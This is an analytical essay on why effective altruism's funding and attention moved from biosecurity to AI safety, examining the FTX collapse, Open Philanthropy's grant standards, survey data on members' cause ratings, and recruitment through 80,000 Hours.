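Sam Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, founded an advocacy group called Guarding Against Pandemics in July 2020. The group asked Congress for a large first payment towards the White House's $65 billion preparedness plan, according to its EA Forum post *Guarding Against Pandemics*. Congress never funded the plan, although Diamond (2022), who investigated the network for the Washington Post, found in *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic* that the group had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in a year and hired at least 26 lobbyists.

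The brothers spent far more on elections. FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) describes a political action committee formed in January 2022 that said it wanted to elect champions of pandemic prevention. By the end of June it had raised $28 million, $23 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried. It spent $10.5 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher new to politics, in a Democratic primary in Oregon, and almost $1 million opposing one of his rivals. Flynn received less than 19% of the vote. Several of the committee's other candidates won their primaries.

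The brothers' network also put $12 million into a California ballot measure that would have paid for public health programmes and testing for new viruses. Its backers postponed the vote to 2024 because it had too little support.

Diamond put the network's spending on pandemic causes at $70 million or more since October 2021. That total overlaps with the Future Fund's grants, so the two can't be added. It also seems to include money promised but not yet spent, because the ballot measure, the political committee, the fund's biosecurity commitments and a $5 million grant for journalism alone come to about $70 million. The political part was around $41 million, as much as EA donors had given to all biosecurity work in 2019.

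Most of that money achieved little, so losing it probably hurt biosecurity less than its size suggests. One pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed sincere but lacked clear goals. Others suspected Sam Bankman-Fried of using pandemics to win allies in Congress who could help him on crypto regulation. The EA Forum post *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* investigated the political committee over similar suspicions.

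After the collapse, politicians who had welcomed the brothers' support distanced themselves, and Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from his group. Many other advocates for pandemic prevention had taken FTX money or asked for it, and some had to explain the connection. AI safety groups had taken FTX money too, but Sam Bankman-Fried's political work had made him a public face of pandemic prevention.

The scandal's effect on policy is harder to show. Parts of the main preparedness law lapsed ten months later, but the known disputes concerned drug shortages, spending and vaccines. Guarding Against Pandemics had also failed to win the $65 billion plan before the scandal, when it had plenty of money and a good reputation.

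### Promised, paid and returned

The Future Fund's leaders resigned as FTX went bankrupt. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health withdrew its announcement of a $1.5 million pandemic grant from the fund.

Money that researchers had already received was also at risk, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover, or claw back, earlier payments for its creditors. ABI (2023), citing Reuters, described researchers who never received promised money and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

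In February 2022, the brothers' family foundation promised ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, $5 million over three years to report on pandemic preparedness and biological threats. ProPublica had received $1.6 million by the time FTX failed, and that December it decided to return the money and planned to continue the reporting with other funding (ProPublica, 2022).

### How much each cause lost

The Future Fund's June report does not separate grants paid from grants promised, so any estimate of the loss requires assumptions. Suppose other longtermist donors were giving $40 million a year to biosecurity, about the 2019 level, and $100 million to AI, between its 2019 and 2024 levels. Suppose also that the Future Fund would have given $200 million in 2023, a modest guess for a fund that had committed $132 million in its first four months.

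| Assumption | Biosecurity money lost | AI money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: half of the June grants never paid | $15 million of $70 million (21%) | $10 million of $120 million (8%) |
| 2022: none of the June grants paid or kept | $30 million of $70 million (43%) | $20 million of $120 million (17%) |
| 2023: same split as in June 2022 | $45 million of $85 million (53%) | $30 million of $130 million (23%) |
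| 2023: same split, without HelixNano | $33 million of $73 million (45%) | $33 million of $133 million (25%) |
| 2023: regrantors' split | $6.5 million of $46.5 million (14%) | $71 million of $171 million (42%) |

Biosecurity loses a much larger share in the first four rows. That share may have been even larger, because other donors may have been giving it less than $40 million. Open Philanthropy's *Operations Associate, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a job notice from around May 2023, put the team's grants since its start at a little over $150 million, or roughly $20 million a year. With that baseline, the third row would show biosecurity losing about 70% of its expected funding for 2023.

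The result reverses in the last row, which is a plausible scenario because the fund called regranting the model it was "most excited about" and had set aside more than $100 million for it. The two causes would have lost equal shares if regrantors had allocated about 70% of the 2023 money. Their share was 23% as of June 2022, so biosecurity probably did lose a larger share, but how much larger depends on plans the fund never carried out.

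A more basic problem with blaming FTX is that the Future Fund did not exist in 2019, when AI and biosecurity funding were level, or in 2024, when Coefficient Giving gave AI 5.6 times as much as biosecurity. Its collapse in 2022 took away money that had arrived only that year. By itself, this would have returned the two causes to roughly where they had been in 2021. The collapse could explain the later gap only if it had lasting effects, such as changing how other funders behaved.

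### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

Within days of FTX's troubles becoming public, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to AI, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. It had no money invested in FTX, but it expected many of the Future Fund's grantees to turn to it for help. Its own assets also lost almost half their value over 2022. This loss may have constrained its budget more than the end of the Future Fund did.

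The pause lasted about seven weeks, until around the end of December. In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained how it had set a new standard for grants. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They divided the list into tiers and estimated how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years. They agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers and some of the fifth. Karnofsky said the choice involved "a heavy dose of intuition".

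About 40% of the money they had given in those 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met it in total. He still expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because there were now so many good projects without funding.

The pause and the rule that followed applied equally to AI and biosecurity. But AI safety was growing quickly in 2023 and could offer more new projects that qualified under the rule, so it might have increased AI's budget while leaving biosecurity's flat.

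This can't be checked, because Karnofsky gave no figures for each cause. Readers asked for the full ranking, and several organisations offered to have their own tiers published, but others worried that people would misread them. In March 2023 Karnofsky took leave to work directly on AI safety. His leave shows how much one of the few people behind the ranking cared about AI safety, though it doesn't show that the ranking favoured AI.

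Open Philanthropy also invited applications from stranded Future Fund grantees in AI, biosecurity and community building. It said in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to rise. A biosecurity group that the Future Fund's staff had liked therefore had to persuade Open Philanthropy's staff as well.

### Who replaced the money

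Smaller donors replaced much more of the lost AI money than of the lost biosecurity money. In 2024 SFF gave $15.0 million to AI, three-quarters of what the Future Fund had promised AI by June 2022. It gave $0.6 million to biosecurity, 2% of what the Future Fund had promised (about 6% if the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is counted). SFF would have given some of the AI money even if FTX had not collapsed, so these figures overstate how much it made up for the loss. But they show that biosecurity groups were unlikely to find a new donor in SFF.

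The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is also a concentrated source. Twelve people recommended grants in its 2025 round, but all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports a personal impression that SFF once spread its money more widely, including to nuclear risk and general resilience. It also notes anecdotally that many earlier grantees had switched to AI in the previous year or two. Those grantees may have followed the money or changed their minds about what mattered.

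Adding Coefficient Giving's grants gives a rough idea of how quickly each field recovered. On the assumptions above, donors had promised about $120 million to AI and about $70 million to biosecurity for 2022. Coefficient Giving and SFF together gave AI $183 million in 2024. They gave biosecurity $31 million in 2024 and $68 million in 2025. AI funding had therefore more than recovered by 2024, while biosecurity funding took until about 2025 to return to roughly its 2022 level, and was still below it after inflation. The comparison leaves out smaller donors, and donors never paid some of the money they had promised for 2022.

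Wealth from AI companies may now widen the gap between AI and biosecurity funding. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce many new donors, and people who became rich by building AI may well prefer to fund work on its risks. That is conjecture so far, and the largest plans include biosecurity. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* names biosecurity as one of three initial subjects for the foundation's programme on resilience to AI, alongside model safety and the effects of AI on children, but gives no budget for it.

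The foundation's work on disease has progressed further. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that by September the foundation was supporting more than $125 million in grants for health and scientific data. Jacob Trefethen, who runs that programme, came from Coefficient Giving, so AI wealth can take experienced grantmakers away from existing funders as well as bring in new money.

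Some of the companies' help comes as technology instead of cash. In May 2026 OpenAI offered approved biodefence developers access to a specialised model (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI promised to support research on preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

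The largest biosecurity plan came from the British government. In October 2026 it committed £100 million to a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing credits and access to models, which can help scientists analyse a pathogen but can't pay for a stockpile of masks.

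### Whether FTX explains the gap

Biosecurity probably lost a larger share of its money than AI did when FTX collapsed, though the evidence for this is weak. Biosecurity funding also recovered more slowly. The collapse could therefore help explain the shift in priorities toward AI. It also came at about the right time to explain why biosecurity funding stayed flat in 2023 and 2024.

The collapse of FTX explains opinion within EA less well. The survey that gave biosecurity its highest average rating ran in November and December 2022, while the scandal was in the news, so embarrassment about Bankman-Fried evidently did not turn members against his favourite cause straight away. It might have done so later, but then it should also have lowered ratings for AI safety, which he also supported, and those kept rising.

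The effect on funding could still have been large. If the Future Fund had survived and given $200 million in 2024, divided as in June 2022, its grants and Coefficient Giving's would together have provided about $198 million for AI and $75 million for biosecurity, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 5.6. With the regrantors' split, the ratio would have been about 6.5. The lower figure assumes that a few staff members would have kept choosing biosecurity in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many other people's priorities. One of the five, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had by then become well known for arguing AGI was only a few years away.

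## Social explanations within effective altruism

The outsiders who chose grants for the FTX Future Fund drew on their own contacts and heavily favoured AI, while the fund's staff favoured biosecurity. Personal contacts may therefore have influenced where the money went.

Several explanations for AI's rise are social in this sense. They could be true even if the arguments for prioritising AI were wrong, and each makes its own prediction:

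| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| More members trained in computing than in biology | Biosecurity struggles to find staff even when it has money |
| Ties to the Bay Area and LessWrong | Members with these ties favour AI more than similar members without them |
| Deference to respected insiders | Members' priorities move towards those of EA's leaders, after a delay |
| The pull of a growing, well-paid field | People favour AI more once they have, or want, a job in it |
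| Recruitment loops | Newcomers who arrive through AI-focused advice favour AI more than other newcomers |

### Training and social ties

Far more EA members have studied computing than biology. Gertsch and Barnett (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, found that computer science (18.9%) and maths (16.1%) were the most common fields of study. Medicine made up 2.8% and "other sciences", which would include biology, made up 9.2%. Even if everyone in that category had been a biologist, computing and maths would have outnumbered biology and medicine by almost three to one. Computer science and maths were again the most common fields in the 2019 survey.

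*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers a selected group of people who were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Of these, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or maths, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The 68% includes biologists as well as programmers, so it doesn't show a lean towards AI.

A programmer can probably picture a career in AI safety more easily than one in biosecurity. Still, few members of the effective altruism community were ready for AI research. Among those who answered the question about experience in the 2019 EA Survey, 27.2% had at least three years of work or graduate study in software engineering, 8.5% in machine learning and only 1% in technical AI safety. Biosecurity also needs engineers and managers, so members' training may have had more effect on which field they considered than on which field could use them.

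The prevalence of computing backgrounds among members helps explain why AI had 4.5 times as many engaged people as biosecurity in 2019, and why so many members could respond when AI jobs multiplied. It can't by itself explain why the balance shifted after 2020, because computing was already the most common background in 2017.

The evidence on social ties is mixed. LessWrong members were much more likely than others to make AI their top priority in 2019. They were also more likely to have machine learning experience (14%, compared with 9% of all respondents), so it is hard to separate the forum's influence from the kind of person who reads it.

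Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* compares respondents to the next year's survey, in 2020, by the link that brought them there. The 90 who came from LessWrong or a related Reddit forum, however, gave longtermist causes an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, below the overall average of 3.3. These ratings combine AI with biosecurity, nuclear security and other long-term risks, so the group may still have favoured AI. It was also the least engaged with EA, which suggests that reading LessWrong doesn't make someone a longtermist unless they also get involved in EA in other ways.

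Living in the Bay Area can't fully explain why members came to prioritize AI over biosecurity. In the 2022 survey, more respondents lived in London (7.3%) than in the Bay Area (6.2%), and British members leaned slightly more towards longtermist causes than Americans did. A few people in the Bay Area could still have had a large effect if they included funders or leaders, but a survey that counts every member equally would not detect it.

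### Engaged members favour AI, but not biosecurity

For the 2024 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities tested how well members' age, gender, ethnicity, student status, year of joining and engagement with EA predicted their rating of each cause. Engagement was the strongest predictor. Highly engaged members rated AI, animal welfare and building the EA movement higher than other members did, and rated global poverty and climate change lower. They gave biosecurity about the same rating as everyone else.

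This is surprising if engagement mainly teaches people longtermist arguments, because those arguments should favour biosecurity too. Rethink Priorities also asked whether members agreed with several ideas common in EA. Members tended to rate AI higher if they thought effects on the very long-term future mattered most, were comfortable with long shots, accepted a higher risk of achieving nothing, or expected most future value to lie in the experiences of digital minds. Support for biosecurity was not associated with agreement with any of these ideas.

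People with many different philosophical views therefore seem to support biosecurity, which may help explain why so many members rate it near the top but so few put it first.

A rise in longtermist belief can't explain AI's recent gains, though. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement that the long-term future matters most went down by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating rose.

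In the 2022 survey, more engaged members rated both AI and biosecurity higher than less engaged members did. In 2024, they still rated AI higher, but not biosecurity. Biosecurity therefore probably lost the most support among the most engaged members, who should face the strongest social pressure. But this comparison is rough, because different people answered the two surveys and the 2024 analysis divided respondents into only two levels of engagement.

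None of this shows whether involvement in EA or support for AI came first. Getting involved might lead people to favour AI, or people who already favour AI might find more jobs and colleagues in EA and so become more involved. The survey's definition of engagement makes these explanations harder to tell apart, because its top level is meant partly for people with EA jobs.

Suppose 1,000 members are evenly split between AI and biosecurity, and EA organisations hire 70 of the AI supporters and 10 of the biosecurity supporters. Among these employees, 88% favour AI, even though nobody has changed their mind.

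Rethink Charity found in 2019 that people who had worked at EA organisations rated both AI and biosecurity higher than other members did. It could not tell whether the jobs attracted people who already had those priorities or whether people adopted the priorities because they wanted the jobs.

The effect of deference is even harder to test. In 2024, EA members who rated AI highly as a cause tended to reject the idea that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. They may think for themselves or defer to EA's own experts. By 2023, many mainstream AI researchers were also warning that AI could cause extinction, so deferring to outside experts no longer clearly meant worrying less about AI.

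The order of events gives deference some support. Leaders polled in 2020 wanted about three times as much for AI as for biosecurity, and by 2024 more than twice as many members put AI first as put biosecurity first. Between those dates, however, members raised their ratings of biosecurity until it was about level with AI. Members who were simply copying their leaders would not have done that. (In biosecurity itself, secrecy gave newcomers a separate reason to defer, but that affected which projects they chose more than how they ranked the field.)

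### Jobs and recruitment

Many EA members want to work at an EA organisation but can't find a job at one. In the 2019 survey, 207 people had such a job. Another 607 had never had one, but had applied for one or planned that kind of career. Nearly a quarter of those asked about obstacles said the difficulty of getting an EA job kept them from becoming more involved.

There were about three hopefuls for every employee, so many people were likely to take the first suitable job they found. AI safety added about 700 jobs between 2022 and 2025, more than four times the number of people who work full-time on existential biological risk. Someone who thought the two causes equally important could easily have ended up in AI just because it was adding so many jobs. Biosecurity had vacancies too, but Snyder-Beattie was mostly looking for founders and experienced grantmakers, and few recent graduates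 could fill those roles.

AI companies' salaries may add to the attraction, and *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests that status may too. The 2024 analysis left out income, so it can't test this. But highly engaged members also gave higher ratings to animal welfare, which few people enter for the pay, so career incentives are unlikely to explain all the differences associated with engagement.

Recruitment can add to a cause's early lead. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that people who had got into EA through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher priority, after controlling for other differences. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, those who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future. In 2024, about six in ten survey respondents said 80,000 Hours had played a part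 in getting them involved in EA.

People who already favoured AI may have been more likely to seek this advice. Even if the advice changed minds, having people in each field recruit others would not necessarily widen the ratio between the two fields. If every ten people in each field recruit two more each year, both fields grow by 20% a year. Starting from 2019's 430 people in AI and 96 in biosecurity, AI's lead would grow from 334 people to about 1,000 in six years, but the ratio would stay at 4.5 to 1. To reach 7 to 1 in the same period, AI would have to grow by about 29% a year while biosecurity grew by 20%, so each person in AI would have to recruit more people, on average, than each person in biosecurity.

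The loop could have had a larger effect on funding. In 2019 donors gave the two fields similar amounts. If they had later divided their money in proportion to the number of engaged people in each field, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would have risen from about 1 to 4.5 without anyone becoming more worried about AI. That is most of the way to the ratio of 5.6 that Coefficient Giving reached in 2024.

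Coefficient Giving cites other reasons for its budgets. But a funder that applies the same standard to both fields may still unintentionally give most of its money to the larger one, because a larger field produces more proposals and has more people who can vouch for one another.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours

When 80,000 Hours decided in March 2025 to concentrate on AGI, it provoked a long argument on the EA Forum about this kind of loop. Many critics accepted that AI was important but objected to losing a trusted route into other causes.

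One person who worked on AI full-time pointed to survey evidence that about 30% of members would not have joined EA without its focus on their top cause. He thought an organisation that attracts people by appealing to a general wish to do good should not commit to a single problem.

An organiser at the University of Chicago said that the EA group there ended its introductory course by asking students to apply to 80,000 Hours for career advice, but would probably stop. The organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting the advice as suitable for every cause when they knew it leaned heavily towards AI.

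Biosecurity had recruited people by this route. A student wrote elsewhere on the EA Forum about moving from clinical medicine to biosecurity after seeing 80,000 Hours' list of problems on its website. The student thought they probably would never have joined EA if 80,000 Hours had covered only AI at the time. This is one person's guess, but biosecurity now risks losing recruits like this student.

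80,000 Hours conceded much of the criticism. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, worried about losing newcomers and said the change "could definitely be a mistake", but she wanted organisations to act on what they believed. The chief executive replied that 80,000 Hours existed to help tackle the most serious global problems, not to recruit people into EA.

Staff had considered a separate website for AI, but they thought the matter was urgent, and a new site would have needed time to build an audience. They would keep their general career guide. They had updated their material on biological and nuclear risks the year before, and had recently expanded their material on mirror bacteria.

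One commenter thought the announcement was an improvement because people could now decide whether they wanted advice from an organisation with such strong views. This is a good answer to the complaint about misleading students, but it does not help a student who would have found biosecurity only by browsing.

Another critic feared that people who concentrate on one way of doing good would eventually lose sight of the good itself. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were "some concerning signs" of this, but had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's usual approach was best for the world. Koehler wanted more research comparing causes.

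untanglerfish, a forum user, suggested a safeguard. 80,000 Hours could promise in advance to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if AI failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The aim was to reassure people in other causes that AI would not take over EA for good.

Sincere beliefs can sustain a recruitment loop. Advisers who think AI is the most pressing problem direct more people to work on it, and some of those people later become advisers. So none of this shows that anyone at 80,000 Hours was following a fashion. Other organisations can weaken the loop. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups and conferences, replied that the centre would continue to promote EA's general principles and help fill the gaps.

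### What chance can explain

Chance may also affect which dangers people notice. *Why we’re scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, published by Vox in April 2023, argued that what people panic about depends more on chance than on the facts. More than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, yet the country had done almost nothing to prevent another pandemic. Meanwhile, the idea that AI might kill everyone had suddenly reached the White House, where a Fox News correspondent read out such a warning at a press briefing.

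The writer had argued for years that AI could end civilisation, and was pleased but mystified by the attention. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous might end civilisation too. Only a few laboratories do that research, so it ought to be much easier to stop than AI development, which involves many companies and a potentially huge market.

The article was about the American public and government, not effective altruists. Lucky headlines in 2023 can't explain why 80,000 Hours had put AI first since 2016, but they could help explain why AI pulled so far ahead after 2022, when journalists, politicians and job seekers all became interested at once. That interest wasn't all luck, because longtermist funders had spent years paying for some of the organisations that drew attention to AI.

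### Fashion or shared evidence

People who learn the same news tend to change their minds at about the same time, which can look like a fashion. If GPT-4 was good evidence that dangerous AI might arrive soon, EA members would have moved towards AI together even if none of them cared what the others thought. The most engaged members might have moved furthest because they followed the news about AI most closely. The 2024 survey results fit this explanation as well as the social ones.

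People outside EA provide a better test, since they saw the same AI systems but had little reason to care about their standing in the movement. AI researchers also brought their forecasts sharply forward in 2023, which is good evidence that social dynamics within EA did not create the belief in shorter timelines. Metaculus is a less independent check because many of its forecasters read LessWrong.

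Someone can expect AGI sooner without concluding that the next dollar should go to AI safety instead of biosecurity. In early 2024, Berger still saw other philanthropists giving little money to address AI risk. Donors outside EA may have cared less about the long-term future, so their reluctance doesn't prove that longtermists favored AI because it was fashionable.

Biosecurity specialists' views would be more informative because they understand biological risk and have little to gain from a shift toward AI. If evidence drove the shift, specialists with no ties to EA should also have become more worried about AI relative to biology, whereas if social pressure drove it, the change should be much stronger among those who work closely with effective altruists.

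Nobody seems to have run that comparison, and specialists' writing only partly answers the question. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that well-informed people still disagree about the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. Mauroni argues in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that people pay too much attention to AI-enabled pandemics and too little to more obvious threats. He quotes Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of a British think tank, who both welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but think it focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups.

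These specialists clearly did not go along with the alarm about AI and biology. But they were discussing which attacks to prepare for, not whether longtermists should work on AI or biosecurity.

Some people within EA have also resisted the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her work on AI, has advised others to leave AI for biosecurity, which she would have been unlikely to do if conformity were very strong.

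A survey that followed the same people over time could show more directly what changed their minds. Rethink Priorities has matched some people's answers from 2022 and 2024 to see how their politics changed, although it could not match about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents. The same method could show whether members raised their rating of AI before or after they took a job in it. If the rating usually rose first, the job probably did not cause the change, though the hope of getting one still might have.

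A long slowdown in AI progress would be another good test of the social explanations. People who moved to AI because of the evidence should then become more willing to work on biosecurity, while those who stay mainly for their jobs and friends would have less reason to move. AI progress has not slowed enough since 2022 to test this.
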